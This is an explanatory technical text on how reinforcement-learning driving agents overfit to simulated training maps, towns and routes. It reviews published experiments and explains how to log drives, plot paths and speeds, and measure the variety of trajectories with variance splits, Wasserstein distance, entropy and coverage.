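In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained some agents on 300 maps of one block each, such as a roundabout or a curve, and others on 100 maps of three blocks each. Both groups saw 300 blocks and learned to drive their training maps. On new three-block maps, the agents trained on three-block maps did better. An agent can thus pass a separate test on each kind of road and still have trouble when different kinds follow one another, so the held-out scenes should include combinations.

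Safety can overfit too. For this experiment, the researchers scattered obstacles on the road and let each episode continue after a crash, adding 1 to a running cost. They trained PPO in two ways. The first simply subtracted crash penalties from the reward. The second, a Lagrangian method, sets a limit d on the cost C and adjusts the weight λ of the penalty during training, so that the policy maximises

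R − λ(C − d),

where R is the return and λ rises while the cost is above the limit. With few training maps, both methods reached a low cost in training and a high cost on unseen maps. More maps reduced the test cost, and the Lagrangian method roughly halved it compared with fixed penalties. An agent's crash record in training is therefore weak evidence of how safely it will drive elsewhere.

The MetaDrive paper repeats these experiments and shows that the ranking of agents can depend on the measure. On unseen maps, SAC with fixed penalties succeeded more often than SAC with the Lagrangian method (80% of episodes against 71%), but it also crashed more, with an average cost of 3.4 against 1.9.

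MetaDrive also lets researchers test agents on real road layouts. Li and colleagues trained agents on up to 1,000 recordings from Waymo, the driverless-car company, and tested them on 100 others. SAC agents trained on more recordings did better on the test recordings. Every agent faced the same hand-picked test scenes, so their test scores can be compared. Later self-play studies train on many thousands of recordings.

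The researchers then used the Waymo scenes to test the PPO agents that had trained on generated maps. Training on more generated maps had closed the gap between one set of generated maps and another, but it didn't make the agents any better at driving on real layouts.

In a third experiment, every agent trained on 100 scenes, but the share of recorded scenes varied from 0 to 100%. As that share rose, success in training fell, probably because the recorded scenes were harder, but success on the real test scenes rose. So a small gap on held-out scenes from the same generator shows only that the agent can handle that generator's roads. If the car is meant for real streets, the test set has to contain real street layouts.

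### Whole new towns

More recent studies test agents in whole unseen towns. Khanzada and Kwon trained agents on six fixed routes in each of CARLA's Town05 and Town06, then tested them on six routes in each of Town03 and Town04. The weather never changed and there was no other traffic, so training and testing differed mainly in the roads. The agents followed the design of DreamerV3, a system that learns to predict what will happen next and trains its policy on the predicted sequences. Khanzada and Kwon trained each method with five seeds and ran 60 test episodes per seed in each new town.

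The standard agent succeeded in 5.3% of episodes in Town03 and 33.4% in Town04. A second agent, trained on camera images with randomly altered brightness, contrast and blur, reached 29.5% and 80.0%. The researchers' own method gave the agent two additional training tasks, which were to predict the general content of future camera images and to avoid internal features that revealed which training town it was in. This agent reached 36.6% in Town03 (95% interval 30.5 to 42.7) and 85.6% in Town04 (84.0 to 87.2).

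These figures are held-out scores. The generalisation gap can't be calculated from them because the paper doesn't report success in the training towns. The same agents' scores differ by 49 points between Town03 and Town04, so a conclusion about "new towns" can depend a lot on which town the tester picked.

The results for individual routes in Town03 show how few scenes lie behind the averages:

| Agent | Route 0 | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Route 4 | Route 5 | Reported average |
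|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 1% | 5.3% |
| Altered images | 98% | 74% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 29.5% |
| Two additional tasks | 69% | 55% | 61% | 25% | 27% | 23% | 36.6% |

The agent trained on altered images could drive two of the routes and none of the other four. Its interval over seeds is narrow, from 27.6% to 31.4%, because all five training runs did about equally well overall. If one instead treats the six routes as a sample of the town's possible routes, the same formula gives an interval from 0% to about 76%. The formula is crude for such lopsided data, but six routes clearly can't establish how well this agent drives in Town03 generally.

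The six route results for the researchers' own agent average about 43%, but the paper reports 36.6% and doesn't explain the difference, which is slightly larger than the reported margin of error. The finding that this agent can drive a wider range of routes is more reliable than the exact percentage.

The agents also received no instructions about where to turn. On the twelve fixed training routes, an agent could learn the correct turn at each junction by recognising the place. In a new town, the camera image doesn't show which way the route goes, so even a flawless driver would sometimes take the wrong turn. Some of the failures in Town03 may therefore come from the design of the task.

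Huang and colleagues trained agents only in Town 2, with three seeds, and tested them on ten routes in each of five towns. The agents were given the next 15 points along the planned route, and part of their reward came from AI models that compared images of the traffic with written descriptions of safe and dangerous situations. They succeeded on 57% of the new routes in Town 2, but on only 3% in Town 1, 10% in Town 3, 7% in Town 4 and 3% in Town 5, an average of 5.8% over the four unfamiliar towns.

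ChatScene-PPO's success rate fell from 40% in Town 2 to an average of 14.3% in the four other towns. The agent that did best in the training town was therefore not the best in new ones. Each town's result comes from 30 attempts (ten routes with three seeds), so a success rate of 3% is a single success. Across the four other towns, the researchers' agent succeeded in about 7 of 120 attempts and ChatScene-PPO in about 17. These counts are too small to rank the agents firmly, but they do show that both drove badly outside Town 2.

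The paper instead emphasises collision speed. When the researchers' agent collided in an unfamiliar town, it was moving at 4.9 km/h on average, compared with 10.8 km/h for ChatScene-PPO. Slower impacts are an advantage, but they don't offset the agent's failure to reach its destination in 94% of attempts.

### New routes in a familiar town

An agent can fail almost completely on new routes in the same town where it trained. In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) trained agents to overtake a slower car in CARLA's Town04 and tested them on other routes in that town. The agent had to pass the car and return to its lane before a finishing line, with no other traffic on the road. One agent, called the teacher, learned from a dense reward that scored its speed, progress and lane discipline throughout the drive.

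On its training routes, the teacher had a success rate of 95.3% and completed the overtake in 71.2% of episodes. On the new routes, these figures fell to 0.2% and 0.7%, although it got ahead of the other car at some point in 8.3% of episodes. The paper defines success in one place as reaching the goal without a collision and in another as completing the overtake without one. Both rates fell by more than 70 percentage points, so the choice of definition doesn't change the conclusion.

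A second agent, the student, had a sparse reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. During training, the researchers kept its internal model of the road close to the teacher's. It succeeded in 93.2% of episodes on the training routes and 6.2% on the new ones. The paper correctly describes the 6.2% as a 27-fold improvement on the teacher, but the student's success rate still fell by 87 percentage points from the training routes to the new ones. None of the agents did well on the new routes, and the researchers didn't run a reference driver on them, so some of the drop may be because the new routes are harder.

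The same paper's lane-following experiment, in the rural Town07, shows why the gap is a poor way to rank agents:

| Agent | Success on training routes | Success on new routes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reward (teacher) | 69.5% | 40.3% | 29.2 |
| Sparse reward only | 0.0% | 1.2% | −1.2 |
| Sparse reward with relabelled drives | 66.3% | 45.5% | 20.8 |
| Sparse reward with the teacher's road model (student) | 92.5% | 49.5% | 43.0 |

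The third agent also learned from copies of its drives in which the software replaced the original goal with a place the car reached. It has the smallest gap apart from the agent that never learned to drive. The student has the largest gap but also the highest success rate on new routes, so an engineer choosing an agent for unfamiliar roads should compare the held-out scores rather than the gaps.

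### What the gap leaves open

The right remedy for a 30-point gap depends on its cause, which can't be identified from the gap alone. More maps wouldn't help an agent whose problem is that every training car follows the same rules.

The gap also doesn't show how the agent drove when it succeeded. In Town04, Khanzada and Kwon's best agent and the one trained on altered images had similar success rates (85.6% and 80.0%) but different average speeds (14.6 km/h and 20.7 km/h). The averages don't show whether either agent slowed for bends or held one speed throughout, and an agent that doesn't slow for bends can still reach its destination on an empty road.

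Failed drives are just as ambiguous. On the new overtaking routes, Khanzada and Kwon's teacher collided about 28 times per kilometre, so it was not just following the slower car safely. It may have pulled out at the same distance on every route and hit whatever was there, or it may have reacted differently, but badly, each time. The success rate would be the same in both cases, but the first behaviour would appear in the recorded trajectories as the same swerve on route after route.

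## Recording drives and plotting paths and speeds

To spot a repeated swerve, an engineer needs a record of the car's position, speed and surroundings. The test software has to log these while the agent drives, because a simulator with random traffic may never produce the same drive again.

### What to log

| Entry | What to record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Scene identifier | Map, route, scenario type, and training or held-out | To compare like with like |
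| Seeds | One each for the simulator, the traffic and the agent's own random choices | To replay a drive |
| Time | Simulated time at every step | Clock time depends on the computer |
| Position and heading | Raw values from the simulator | To plot paths |
| Speed | Measured speed, in fixed units | To plot speed profiles |
| Controls | Steering, throttle and brake | To tell a steady command from a car that can't go any faster |
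| Nearby traffic | Position, heading and speed of each road user, and the state of traffic lights | To see what the agent was, or wasn't, reacting to |
| Outcome | Why the drive ended, and where | To mark failures on the plots |

A map and a route don't fully identify a scene. *TorchDriveEnv* (Lavington, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that fills each scene with traffic from a learned model, so two drives along one route can begin with different cars in different places. *D'BEAST* (2026) trains a CARLA agent on a 232-metre loop where a pedestrian crosses in 80% of the training episodes. If the recording left out the pedestrian, it would not show whether the agent braked for a person or out of habit.

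The agent's own observations are a poor substitute for the simulator's raw values. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) gives its agent the car's distance from the lane centre as a number between 0 and 1. That is enough to reward lane keeping, but it leaves out which side of the centre the car is on, so cutting a corner and swinging wide could look identical in a log of those numbers.

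It also helps to record the maneuver separately from the outcome, because an agent that overtakes and then crashes has a different problem from one that never pulls out. In their overtaking experiment, Khanzada and Kwon logged whether the agent passed the car ahead at any point, regardless of what happened afterwards.

### Distance along the route and sideways offset

Positions on a town map are hard to compare across roads. Two left turns in different parts of town have different coordinates and may point in different directions, even if the agent drives both the same way. Road-aligned coordinates, also called Frenet coordinates, give the car's position relative to its route instead. The distance s runs along a reference line, usually the centre of the intended lane, to the point nearest the car. The offset d is the car's sideways distance from that point.

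If the nearest point is (x₀, y₀) and the route runs at angle θ there, a car at (x, y) has the offset

d = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ,

with positive values to the left. On a route running due north (θ = 90°, with x pointing east), a car half a metre west of the line has d = 0.5. CARLA's y-axis points the opposite way, so there the same formula gives positive values to the right. Subtracting θ from the car's heading gives the heading error, the angle between the car and the road.

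The conversion can go wrong where a route crosses itself, because the nearest point can jump to the wrong stretch of road, so the software should search only close to the previous point. The reference line must also stay in its original lane when the car changes lanes. Otherwise, a change into a lane 3.5 metres to the left shows up as a drift to 1.75 metres, a jump to −1.75 and a drift back to zero, which looks like a recording error.

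An engineer needs to see the paths both in road-aligned coordinates and on a town map, because either view alone can mislead. Road-aligned coordinates remove the shape of the road, so a well-driven left turn, right turn and straight all become a line near d = 0, and a stack of flat lines is not evidence of monotonous driving. On a town map, the paths look varied whenever the roads are, even if the agent takes every bend at the same speed.

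A small average offset from the reference path doesn't guarantee that an agent will reach its goal. The agent in *CORAL* (2026) stayed within 0.35 metres of its reference path on average in each of eight CARLA towns. It reached its goal in 99% of drives in the town where it trained, but its success rate in the other seven fell as low as 68%.

### Sampled or most probable actions

Before recording, the engineer must decide how the agent picks its actions. An agent approaching a parked van might give a 55% probability to pulling out and 45% to waiting. If the software samples from these probabilities, about 11 drives in 20 will go around the van. If it always takes the most probable action, all 20 will, so identical drives under this setting are not evidence of overfitting.

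DiffusionDrive, a planner trained on recordings, proposes 20 candidate paths for each scene and ranks them by confidence. On a measure of how far apart plans lie, *Devil is in Narrow Policy* reports 0.571 for the candidates and 0.037 for the top-ranked plans, with little change in the driving score (87.6 and 88.1). The paper treats the drop in variety as confirmation that the planner's policy is narrow, but the same network produced all the candidates, so much of the variety was lost at the selection step.

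Taking the most probable action is still a sensible choice for comparing scenes, because it removes the agent's own randomness. The engineer can then vary the scene slightly to make repeated drives informative. In *D'BEAST*, the agent always takes its highest-rated action during tests. It is tested from 20 slightly different starting poses and must reach the goal from at least 16 of them before moving to the next stage of training.

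Repeated drives can differ even when nothing is changed deliberately. Delavari and colleagues had their agents always take the most probable action and ran five episodes on each route. On four routes with one turn each, one agent succeeded in 70% of episodes, or 14 out of 20. If the repeats on each route had been identical, the number of successes would have been a multiple of five, so something other than the choice of action must have varied. Running one scene twice with the same seeds and comparing the logs is a quick check for such variation.

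Sampling is the better setting for studying variety within a scene. *Control-ITRA* (2025), which presents a driving model trained on human traffic, uses 30 different traffic starts for each location and target speed and samples four rollouts from each start. Differences among the four rollouts come from sampling, while consistent differences between starts suggest an effect of the traffic.

Sampled plans also differ from sampled drives, because a plan shows what the agent planned to do at one moment, while a drive also shows how it dealt with the consequences. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) plots ten planned trajectories for each scene without discarding any, and notes that they illustrate the learned distribution "rather than closed-loop performance".

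### Drives that end early

A log used for diagnosis has to include failed drives, because those are the ones that most need explaining. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) keeps only successful episodes, about 19,000 of them, which is reasonable for a training set meant to provide examples of correct driving.

Missing drives can even make an average show behaviour that no car showed. Suppose 12 cars approach a bend at a constant 5 m/s and 8 approach at a constant 10 m/s. The 8 fast cars leave the road at the bend, where their recordings stop. The average speed is 7 m/s before the bend and 5 m/s after it, so a plot of the average appears to show the agent slowing for the bend, although no car braked. Plotting a line for each drive, with a cross where a failed drive ended, avoids this mistake.

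The rules for ending an episode affect the plots too. *InDRiVE* (2025) ends a drive the first time the car touches a lane marking. Under this rule, an agent that cuts corners produces short, tidy paths. For diagnosis, it's better to record the fault and let the drive continue, if the simulator allows it.

Reinforcement-learning software often marks the end of an episode with two flags, as Lavington and colleagues' simulator does. "Terminated" normally means that something in the scene ended the drive, and "truncated" means that the drive was cut short, typically by a time limit. These flags don't distinguish a collision from a red-light violation, so the log should also record the specific reason the drive ended. A careful driver behind a slow lorry can run out of time, so a truncated drive isn't necessarily a failure.

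### Overlaid paths coloured by speed

The simplest plot shows every drive through one scene on a map, coloured by speed. The lines should be partly transparent, or a hundred drives will look like one thick band. Every panel should use the same colour scale, in real units.

A tight bundle of lines means the car kept returning to the same path. Where the lines fan out, small differences grew into large ones. If the colour stays constant through a sharp bend, the agent isn't slowing for it. If the same swerve appears in every drive, the next step is to check the traffic log for something the car was swerving around.

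Agarwal, de Beaucorps and de Charette (2021) give a good example of plotted drives in *Goal-constrained Sparse Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Driving*. They trained three policies in CARLA, one each for driving straight, turning left and turning right, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The observation included an overhead map of the road, and there was no other traffic. They then overlaid 100 runs of each policy, both on the training roads and on unseen ones.

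The colours show that the agents slowed before turns, although the reward had no explicit term for this. The paths wiggle but stay near the middle of the road, and in turns the cars move to one side first and then cut the corner. The plots for seen and unseen roads look similar, so they show no sign that the agents had memorised particular places.

A navigation system switches between the three policies, so some of the variety between turns comes from the system's design, and these plots can't show whether a single policy would drive left and right turns differently. The colour scale shows relative speed, so readers can't tell from it how slow the cars were. They averaged 10.5 km/h, barely above the 9 km/h needed to cover 100 metres within the 40-second limit.

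The agents were also tested on unseen roads, where they reached goals 100 metres away in 82% of runs, 200 metres away in 66% and 300 metres away in 41%. They had never trained on goals beyond 100 metres. The paper doesn't give success rates for the training roads, so the similarity of the plots is the only evidence of a small generalisation gap.

### Speed against distance

Plotting speed against distance along the route puts a given bend at the same point on the horizontal axis for every drive. For drives on different roads, measuring distance from a shared landmark, such as the stop line, lines up the junctions.

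A competent driver's speed curve dips at bends and obstacles, and the dips for obstacles move when the obstacles do. A flat line means that the agent ignored both. A dip that never moves, whatever the traffic, suggests that the agent is reacting to the location. For example, the left-turning agent that memorised its approach would slow between 20 and 34 metres in every drive, with or without oncoming cars. The plot doesn't show how long the agent waits, because a one-second stop and a one-minute stop both appear as a single point at zero speed. Scenes with traffic lights or queues therefore also need a plot of speed against time.

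Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2023) give the clearest published case of a flat speed profile in *High-speed Autonomous Racing using Trajectory-aided Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated small race cars with speed capped at 6 m/s. Their baseline agent, which was rewarded for speed along the track and penalised for distance from the centre line, held close to 6 m/s through both straights and corners on part of a training track. A conventional planner slowed down for the corners, and so did a second agent rewarded for choosing speeds and steering angles close to the planner's.

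The paper plots the slip angle, the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel, below the speed curves. The baseline agent's slip angle regularly passed 15 degrees and sometimes 30, so the car was sliding around the corners. The simulator assumes that a tyre's sideways force rises in proportion to the slip angle, which is accurate only up to about 8 degrees, so it gave the agent grip that real tyres wouldn't provide.

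This is a fault, but not policy overfitting as defined here, because the agent also did badly in training. It completed fewer than a quarter of its laps on three of the four tracks, including the one in the plot, although its completion rate on that track was 50% in another experiment in the same paper. Evans and colleagues did run a held-out test, in which agents trained on one track raced on the other three. Both kinds of agent finished fewer laps than agents did on their own training tracks, and the baseline did worse than the other kind on every track. But all four tracks share one tyre model, so the trick could be exposed by the slip plot but not by any choice of held-out track.

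### Speed histograms for each scenario type

A histogram of speed shows how often the agent drove at each speed. It gives more information than the mean and standard deviation, which *COVLM-RL* (2025) reports for its agents. An agent that spends half its time at 10 km/h and half at 30 km/h has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, but an agent that usually drives close to 20 km/h could have the same mean and standard deviation.

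The engineer should draw a separate speed histogram for each scenario type. If the peaks for left turns, motorway merges and parked cars are all at the same speed, the agent may be ignoring the differences between them. A single histogram that pools all the scenarios can hide this.

A speed histogram also depends on whether the software counts by time or by distance. If a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and then drives for 30 seconds at 10 m/s, half of the time steps are at zero speed. Counting by distance would leave out the wait. Either method is fine as long as every histogram uses the same one.

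In *HAD-Gen*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) compared speed distributions by driving style. They sorted vehicles in drone recordings of motorway traffic into cautious, normal and aggressive drivers, inferred a reward for each group and trained a policy on each reward. They plotted the speeds as violin plots, which are smoothed histograms drawn symmetrically about a vertical axis. The cautious policy has the narrowest distribution, with a median of about 40 m/s. The aggressive policy has the widest, with extreme speeds that the others never reach.

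The narrow distribution here reflects a driving style, and a steady speed is often appropriate on a motorway. The extremes of the wide distribution may come from a reward fitted to very little data, since only 7 of the 10,080 vehicles counted as aggressive. The plots also pool many cars, so they can't show whether each car varied its speed or different cars held different steady speeds.

Wang and colleagues tested the policies on two held-out recordings from the same map, where the normal policy reached its goal 91% of the time. Its speeds were neither the most nor the least varied among the policies. The simulated cars' speeds peaked at about 40 m/s, against 35 m/s for the human drivers in the recordings. *Control-ITRA* makes the same kind of comparison with its training data. For an agent trained purely on reward, a reference driver in the same scenes can supply the speed histogram for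 comparison.

### Plots as evidence of overfitting

No urban-driving study from 2025 or 2026 appears to use monotonous plotted trajectories as evidence that a reinforcement-learning agent has overfitted. The closest is *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026), which covers planners trained on recordings. It examines NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned paths in recorded scenes, and in which 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Poh et al. trained each planner twice, once on the standard training set and once on a set that shares almost no locations with its test scenes.

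A map of one left turn shows the planned paths together with the training drives that had passed through the same place. The planners trained on those drives followed them closely and stayed on the road. The versions with no training data from that place turned too far left and went off the road. The planners trained on the drives also predicted stretches of road that were not visible to any camera.

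A good driver on the same road would follow much the same path, so the overlay alone wouldn't prove memorisation. The stronger evidence is a test on 7,941 scenes that neither version had trained on. DiffusionDrive scored 87.5 out of 100 with the standard training set and 81.4 with the other. The difference was 6.9 points where a standard training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 elsewhere, which is within the margin of error. A planner with no cameras or other sensors, and so no way to recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points overall.

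An earlier study removed one city, Pittsburgh, from the training data, found no drop in another planner's performance, and reached the opposite conclusion. Its test included artificially re-rendered views. Poh and colleagues repeated the removal with two planners on the original recordings, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. It is still unknown whether memorised places also help in re-rendered scenes.

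An engineer can adapt this overlay to a reinforcement-learning agent by saving rollouts from the end of training and drawing them beneath the test drives. The comparison is most informative when the scene has changed enough to require a different path. If a parked van is gone but the agent still follows its training path around the empty space, it is probably responding to the location rather than to an obstacle.

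## Putting numbers on the variety of paths and speeds

Plots show a few scenes at a time, so an engineer needs numbers to compare two agents, or one agent before and after retraining. But many common measures of variety score a noisy agent the same as one that adapts to the road, and some score the noisy agent higher.

### Two agents with the same speeds

In an invented example, two agents each drive four scenes four times. Both stay exactly in the centre of the lane and, in each drive, hold a constant speed for the five seconds studied.

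| Scene | Erratic agent's speeds (m/s) | Average | Adaptive agent's speeds (m/s) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 6, 7, 9, 10 | 8 | 9, 10, 10, 10 | 9.75 |
| Gentle bend | 6, 7, 9, 10 | 8 | 9, 9, 9, 10 | 9.25 |
| Right turn | 6, 7, 9, 10 | 8 | 6, 7, 7, 7 | 6.75 |
| Left turn | 6, 7, 9, 10 | 8 | 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6.25 |

The erratic agent's speed does not depend on the scene. The adaptive agent slows for the turns and drives each scene in much the same way every time. But each agent has four drives at each of 6, 7, 9 and 10 m/s. Their pooled speeds have the same histogram, mean (8 m/s) and standard deviation (1.58 m/s), so no measure calculated from the pooled speeds can distinguish the agents.

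### Splitting the speed variance

The most useful step is to split the variance into a part within scenes and a part between them. Let v_sk be the speed in drive k of scene s, v̄_s the average speed in that scene and v̄ the average over all drives. Each drive's deviation from the overall average has two parts:

v_sk − v̄ = (v_sk − v̄_s) + (v̄_s − v̄).

Squaring both sides and averaging over all drives gives

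total variance = average variance within scenes + variance of the scene averages.

The cross term disappears because deviations from a scene's own average add up to zero. The result is exact if every scene has the same number of drives and each variance is a plain average of squared deviations.

| Agent | Total variance | Within scenes | Between scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
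| Adaptive | 2.50 | 0.19 | 2.31 |

Random wobble raises the first term, and adapting to the scene raises the second. If the second term is low across scenes that call for different speeds, the driving is monotonous, however large the first term is. The same formula works for paths if the engineer replaces speed with the car's sideways offset at a chosen point on the route.

With few drives per scene, random variation within scenes inflates the second term, the variance of the scene averages. The erratic agent's scene averages are all exactly 8 only because the example uses tidy numbers. If its speeds were random with a variance of 2.5, each average of four drives would have a noise variance of 2.5/4, or about 0.6, and the agent would seem to adapt a little. With twenty drives per scene, the noise variance would be about 0.1. The engineer can also correct for this noise by dividing the estimated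 variance within scenes by the number of drives per scene and subtracting the result from the variance of the scene averages. Both variances should use the usual sample formula, which divides by one less than the number of values.

The calculation also needs one number from each drive, such as the speed at the stop line or the lowest speed on the approach. Suppose an agent always slows from 10 to 4 m/s for a bend. Pooling the speeds from every time step would count this braking as variance within the scene, even though the drives are identical.

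A high second term doesn't show that the agent adapts in the right direction. If the adaptive agent swapped its speeds between the straight road and the left turn, and between the gentle bend and the right turn, the term would still be 2.31. Comparison with a reference driver can reveal the error. Suppose the driver averages 10, 9, 7 and 6 m/s in the four scenes. The root-mean-square difference between the agent's scene averages and the driver's is 0.25 m/s for the adaptive agent, 1.58 for the erratic one and 3.09 for the one with swapped speeds.

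The engineer should calculate both terms on held-out scenes as well, because memorising each training junction separately also raises the second term.

### Distances between trajectories

Most published measures of variety start from the distance between two trajectories. If p_t and p′_t are the two cars' positions at step t, and the drives last T steps, then

average distance = (1/T) Σ ‖p_t − p′_t‖,

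final distance = ‖p_T − p′_T‖.

The engineer averages either one over all pairs of drives through the same scene. *Diverse Probabilistic Trajectory Forecasting with Admissibility Constraints* (2023) uses related measures, average and final self distance, because they measure the spread of a set of predictions without comparing them to what the recorded driver did. It also checks the predictions against the drivable area, since predictions that leave the road also raise these measures.

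These distances compare positions at the same moment, so they mix differences in path with differences in timing. In any scene of the example, two of the erratic agent's drives differ in speed by 2.33 m/s on average, so the cars are 11.7 metres apart along the route after five seconds. The adaptive agent's drives differ by 0.5 m/s, so they end up 2.5 metres apart. Averaged over the five seconds, the distances are about half as large. The erratic agent therefore seems nearly five times as varied, although both agents drive the same line down the middle of the lane. Comparing sideways offsets at equal distances along the route would give zero for both.

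*CRITERIA* (2023), a set of tests for programs that predict traffic, measures variety in path and speed separately. One measure compares the angles of the predicted trajectories, regardless of their lengths, to capture sideways spread. The other compares how the trajectories speed up and slow down. If the second value is low and the first is normal, an engineer knows to look at the speeds.

*Drive-JEPA* (2026) measures overlap instead. It widens each planned path into a corridor 2 metres wide and calculates how much of the area covered by all the corridors each one fills. Since every corridor lies inside the combined area, the formula reduces to

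diversity = 1 − (average area of one corridor) / (area covered by all of them).

Identical paths score 0, and N separate paths of equal area score 1 − 1/N. Speed affects the score only through path length, because a faster plan reaches further in the same time. The erratic agent's four drives cover 30, 35, 45 and 50 metres of the same lane. Their mean length is 40 metres and the longest is 50, so the score is 1 − 40/50 = 0.2. Two plans that follow the same path to the same endpoint would score 0 even if one braked early and the other late.

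In DIVER, Song and colleagues scale a pairwise measure to run from 0 to 1 and interpret a high value as richer coverage of intentions such as lane changes, braking and yielding. That interpretation needs support from the plots, because aimless differences between the plans would also raise the score.

The average distance between pairs of drives can fall when a drive is added, even though the set is no less varied. If two drives end 10 metres apart, the average distance is 10 metres, and adding a third drive that ends halfway between them lowers it to 6.7. *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?* (2022), a plan for comparing 47 measures of how varied a set of test roads is, notes that an average isn't guaranteed to rise when the set grows. Average distance is therefore a poor way to decide whether a new scene has added variety.

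### Distances between speed histograms

The Wasserstein distance between two speed histograms is the average amount by which speeds would have to change to turn one histogram into the other. With n drives in each, the engineer sorts both lists of speeds from lowest to highest and calculates

W = (1/n) Σ |v₍ᵢ₎ − w₍ᵢ₎|,

where v₍ᵢ₎ and w₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th lowest speeds. For the adaptive agent's straight road and left turn, the differences are 3, 4, 4 and 3, so W is 3.5 m/s. Over all six pairs of scenes it averages 2.17 m/s for the adaptive agent and zero for the erratic one. The result is in metres per second, which makes it easy to judge.

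The distance between the two agents' pooled histograms, by contrast, is zero. *BITS* (2022), a traffic simulator that learns from recordings, compares simulated and recorded driving in this way, using histograms of speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that such comparisons over a whole dataset showed limited sensitivity in its experiments.

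A variant measures how far trajectories depart from a reference drive that goes straight ahead without accelerating. *SMART* (2020), a paper on predicting traffic, uses this measure. In its simplest form, the distance is the average size of the car's acceleration or sideways deviation. By this measure, the paper's simulated drives were more varied than those recorded in KITTI and Argoverse, two datasets in which most vehicles went nearly straight. A weakness for diagnosis is that a winding road raises the sideways figure for any driver who follows it.

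Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how easily one could tell which of two histograms a speed came from. If P and Q give the share of drives in each speed bin, and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

It runs from 0 bits for identical histograms to 1 bit for histograms that don't overlap. With bins 1 m/s wide, the adaptive agent's value is 0.19 bits between the straight road and the gentle bend, and 1 bit between the straight road and either turn.

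Once the histograms stop overlapping, the divergence can't rise any further, so a difference of 3 m/s gives the same value as one of 30 m/s. The divergence also depends on where the bins begin. If an agent always drives one scene at 8.9 m/s and another at 9.1 m/s, and a bin ends at 9, the divergence is the full 1 bit, although the Wasserstein distance is only 0.2 m/s. The Wasserstein distance is usually the better choice for speeds, while the divergence is more useful for categories with no natural distance between them.

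### Coverage of positions and speeds

Coverage counts how much of the available space an agent uses. The engineer divides the possible combinations of sideways offset and speed into cells, for instance half a metre by 1 m/s, and calculates

coverage = cells visited / cells that a competent driver could use.

With cells of that size, the erratic agent visits four cells in every scene of the example, and the adaptive agent visits two. Pooled over all the scenes, both agents visit the same four cells. High coverage within a scene therefore tends to indicate wobble, but high pooled coverage could come from either agent.

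*BITS* divides a map into squares of 2 by 2 metres and counts the squares that five simulations from the same starting conditions cover. A second measure is the Wasserstein distance between the coverage maps of different simulations, which also reflects how often the traffic used each square. Neither measure includes speed directly.

Plain coverage, the number of cells that cars crossed, can't fall as an engineer adds drives, so comparing agents requires the same number of drives from each. It also counts a cell that one skidding car crossed the same as a cell that a hundred cars used. Counting only successful drives removes some of this distortion but hides failures, which the report should then list separately.

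### Entropy of maneuvers

Speeds and offsets don't show directly whether an agent ever overtakes or gives way. For that, the engineer sorts the drives into maneuver classes and calculates the entropy of their shares p₁, p₂ and so on:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next maneuver is. If an agent keeps its lane in 90% of drives, stops in 5% and changes lanes in 5%, the entropy is 0.57 bits. If it did each in a third of drives, the entropy would be 1.58 bits, the maximum for three maneuvers.

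Whether 0.57 bits indicates a fault depends on what the routes require. If 90% of the test scenes are open road where the car should keep its lane, 0.57 bits is right, and 1.58 would mean much needless stopping and swerving. If the scenes require the three maneuvers equally often, 0.57 is far too low. Classes that the navigation system dictates, such as left, right and straight on, are the least informative, because any agent that follows its route will match them. Stopping, yielding, overtaking and waiting are better choices.

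Matching the required entropy isn't enough either. An agent that picks among three maneuvers at random also reaches 1.58 bits. As with variance, the remedy is to split the total:

pooled entropy = average entropy within scene types + information the scene type gives about the maneuver.

Suppose three scene types occur equally often and each calls for a different maneuver. An agent that always performs the right one has no entropy within a scene type, so all 1.58 bits of its maneuver entropy are information shared between scene type and maneuver. For the random agent, this information is zero. But an agent that consistently stops where it should overtake and overtakes where it should stop also scores 1.58 bits. A table of required against actual maneuvers is worth printing next to any entropy figure because it reveals this mistake.

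Entropy estimated from a small sample is too low on average, by roughly (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits for K maneuver classes and N independent drives. With three classes and twenty drives, the error is about 0.07 bits. Splitting a class raises the entropy, so two studies can be compared only if they sort maneuvers in the same way.

### Variety among many policies

Some of the most developed measures compare policies with one another. *Behaviorally Diverse Traffic Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (Shiroshita, Maruyama and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for creating a varied set of skilled drivers for simulated traffic. Its main scene was a right turn across the oncoming lane in Japan, where traffic drives on the left. The car had a top speed of 2 m/s and 25 seconds to reach its goal without a collision.

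Their first measure, inter-policy diversity, uses the average distance defined above. For two policies π and π′ it is

D(π, π′) = average of d(τ_s(π), τ_s(π′)) over the scenes where both succeed,

where τ_s(π) is the trajectory of π in scene s and d is the average distance up to the end of the shorter trajectory. The researchers then average D over all pairs of policies. The cut-off means that d ignores whatever the slower car does after the faster one has arrived.

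A set of policies could score well on the first measure by forming two distant clusters. The second measure, overall diversity, is meant to reveal gaps between clusters. It is the Wasserstein distance between the policies' successful trajectories and a reference set that covers many ways of making the turn, so a lower value is better, despite the measure's name. To build the reference set, the researchers randomly varied the speed and steering of a hand-drawn turn, had a simple controller follow the resulting trajectories, and kept the drives that reached the goal safely.

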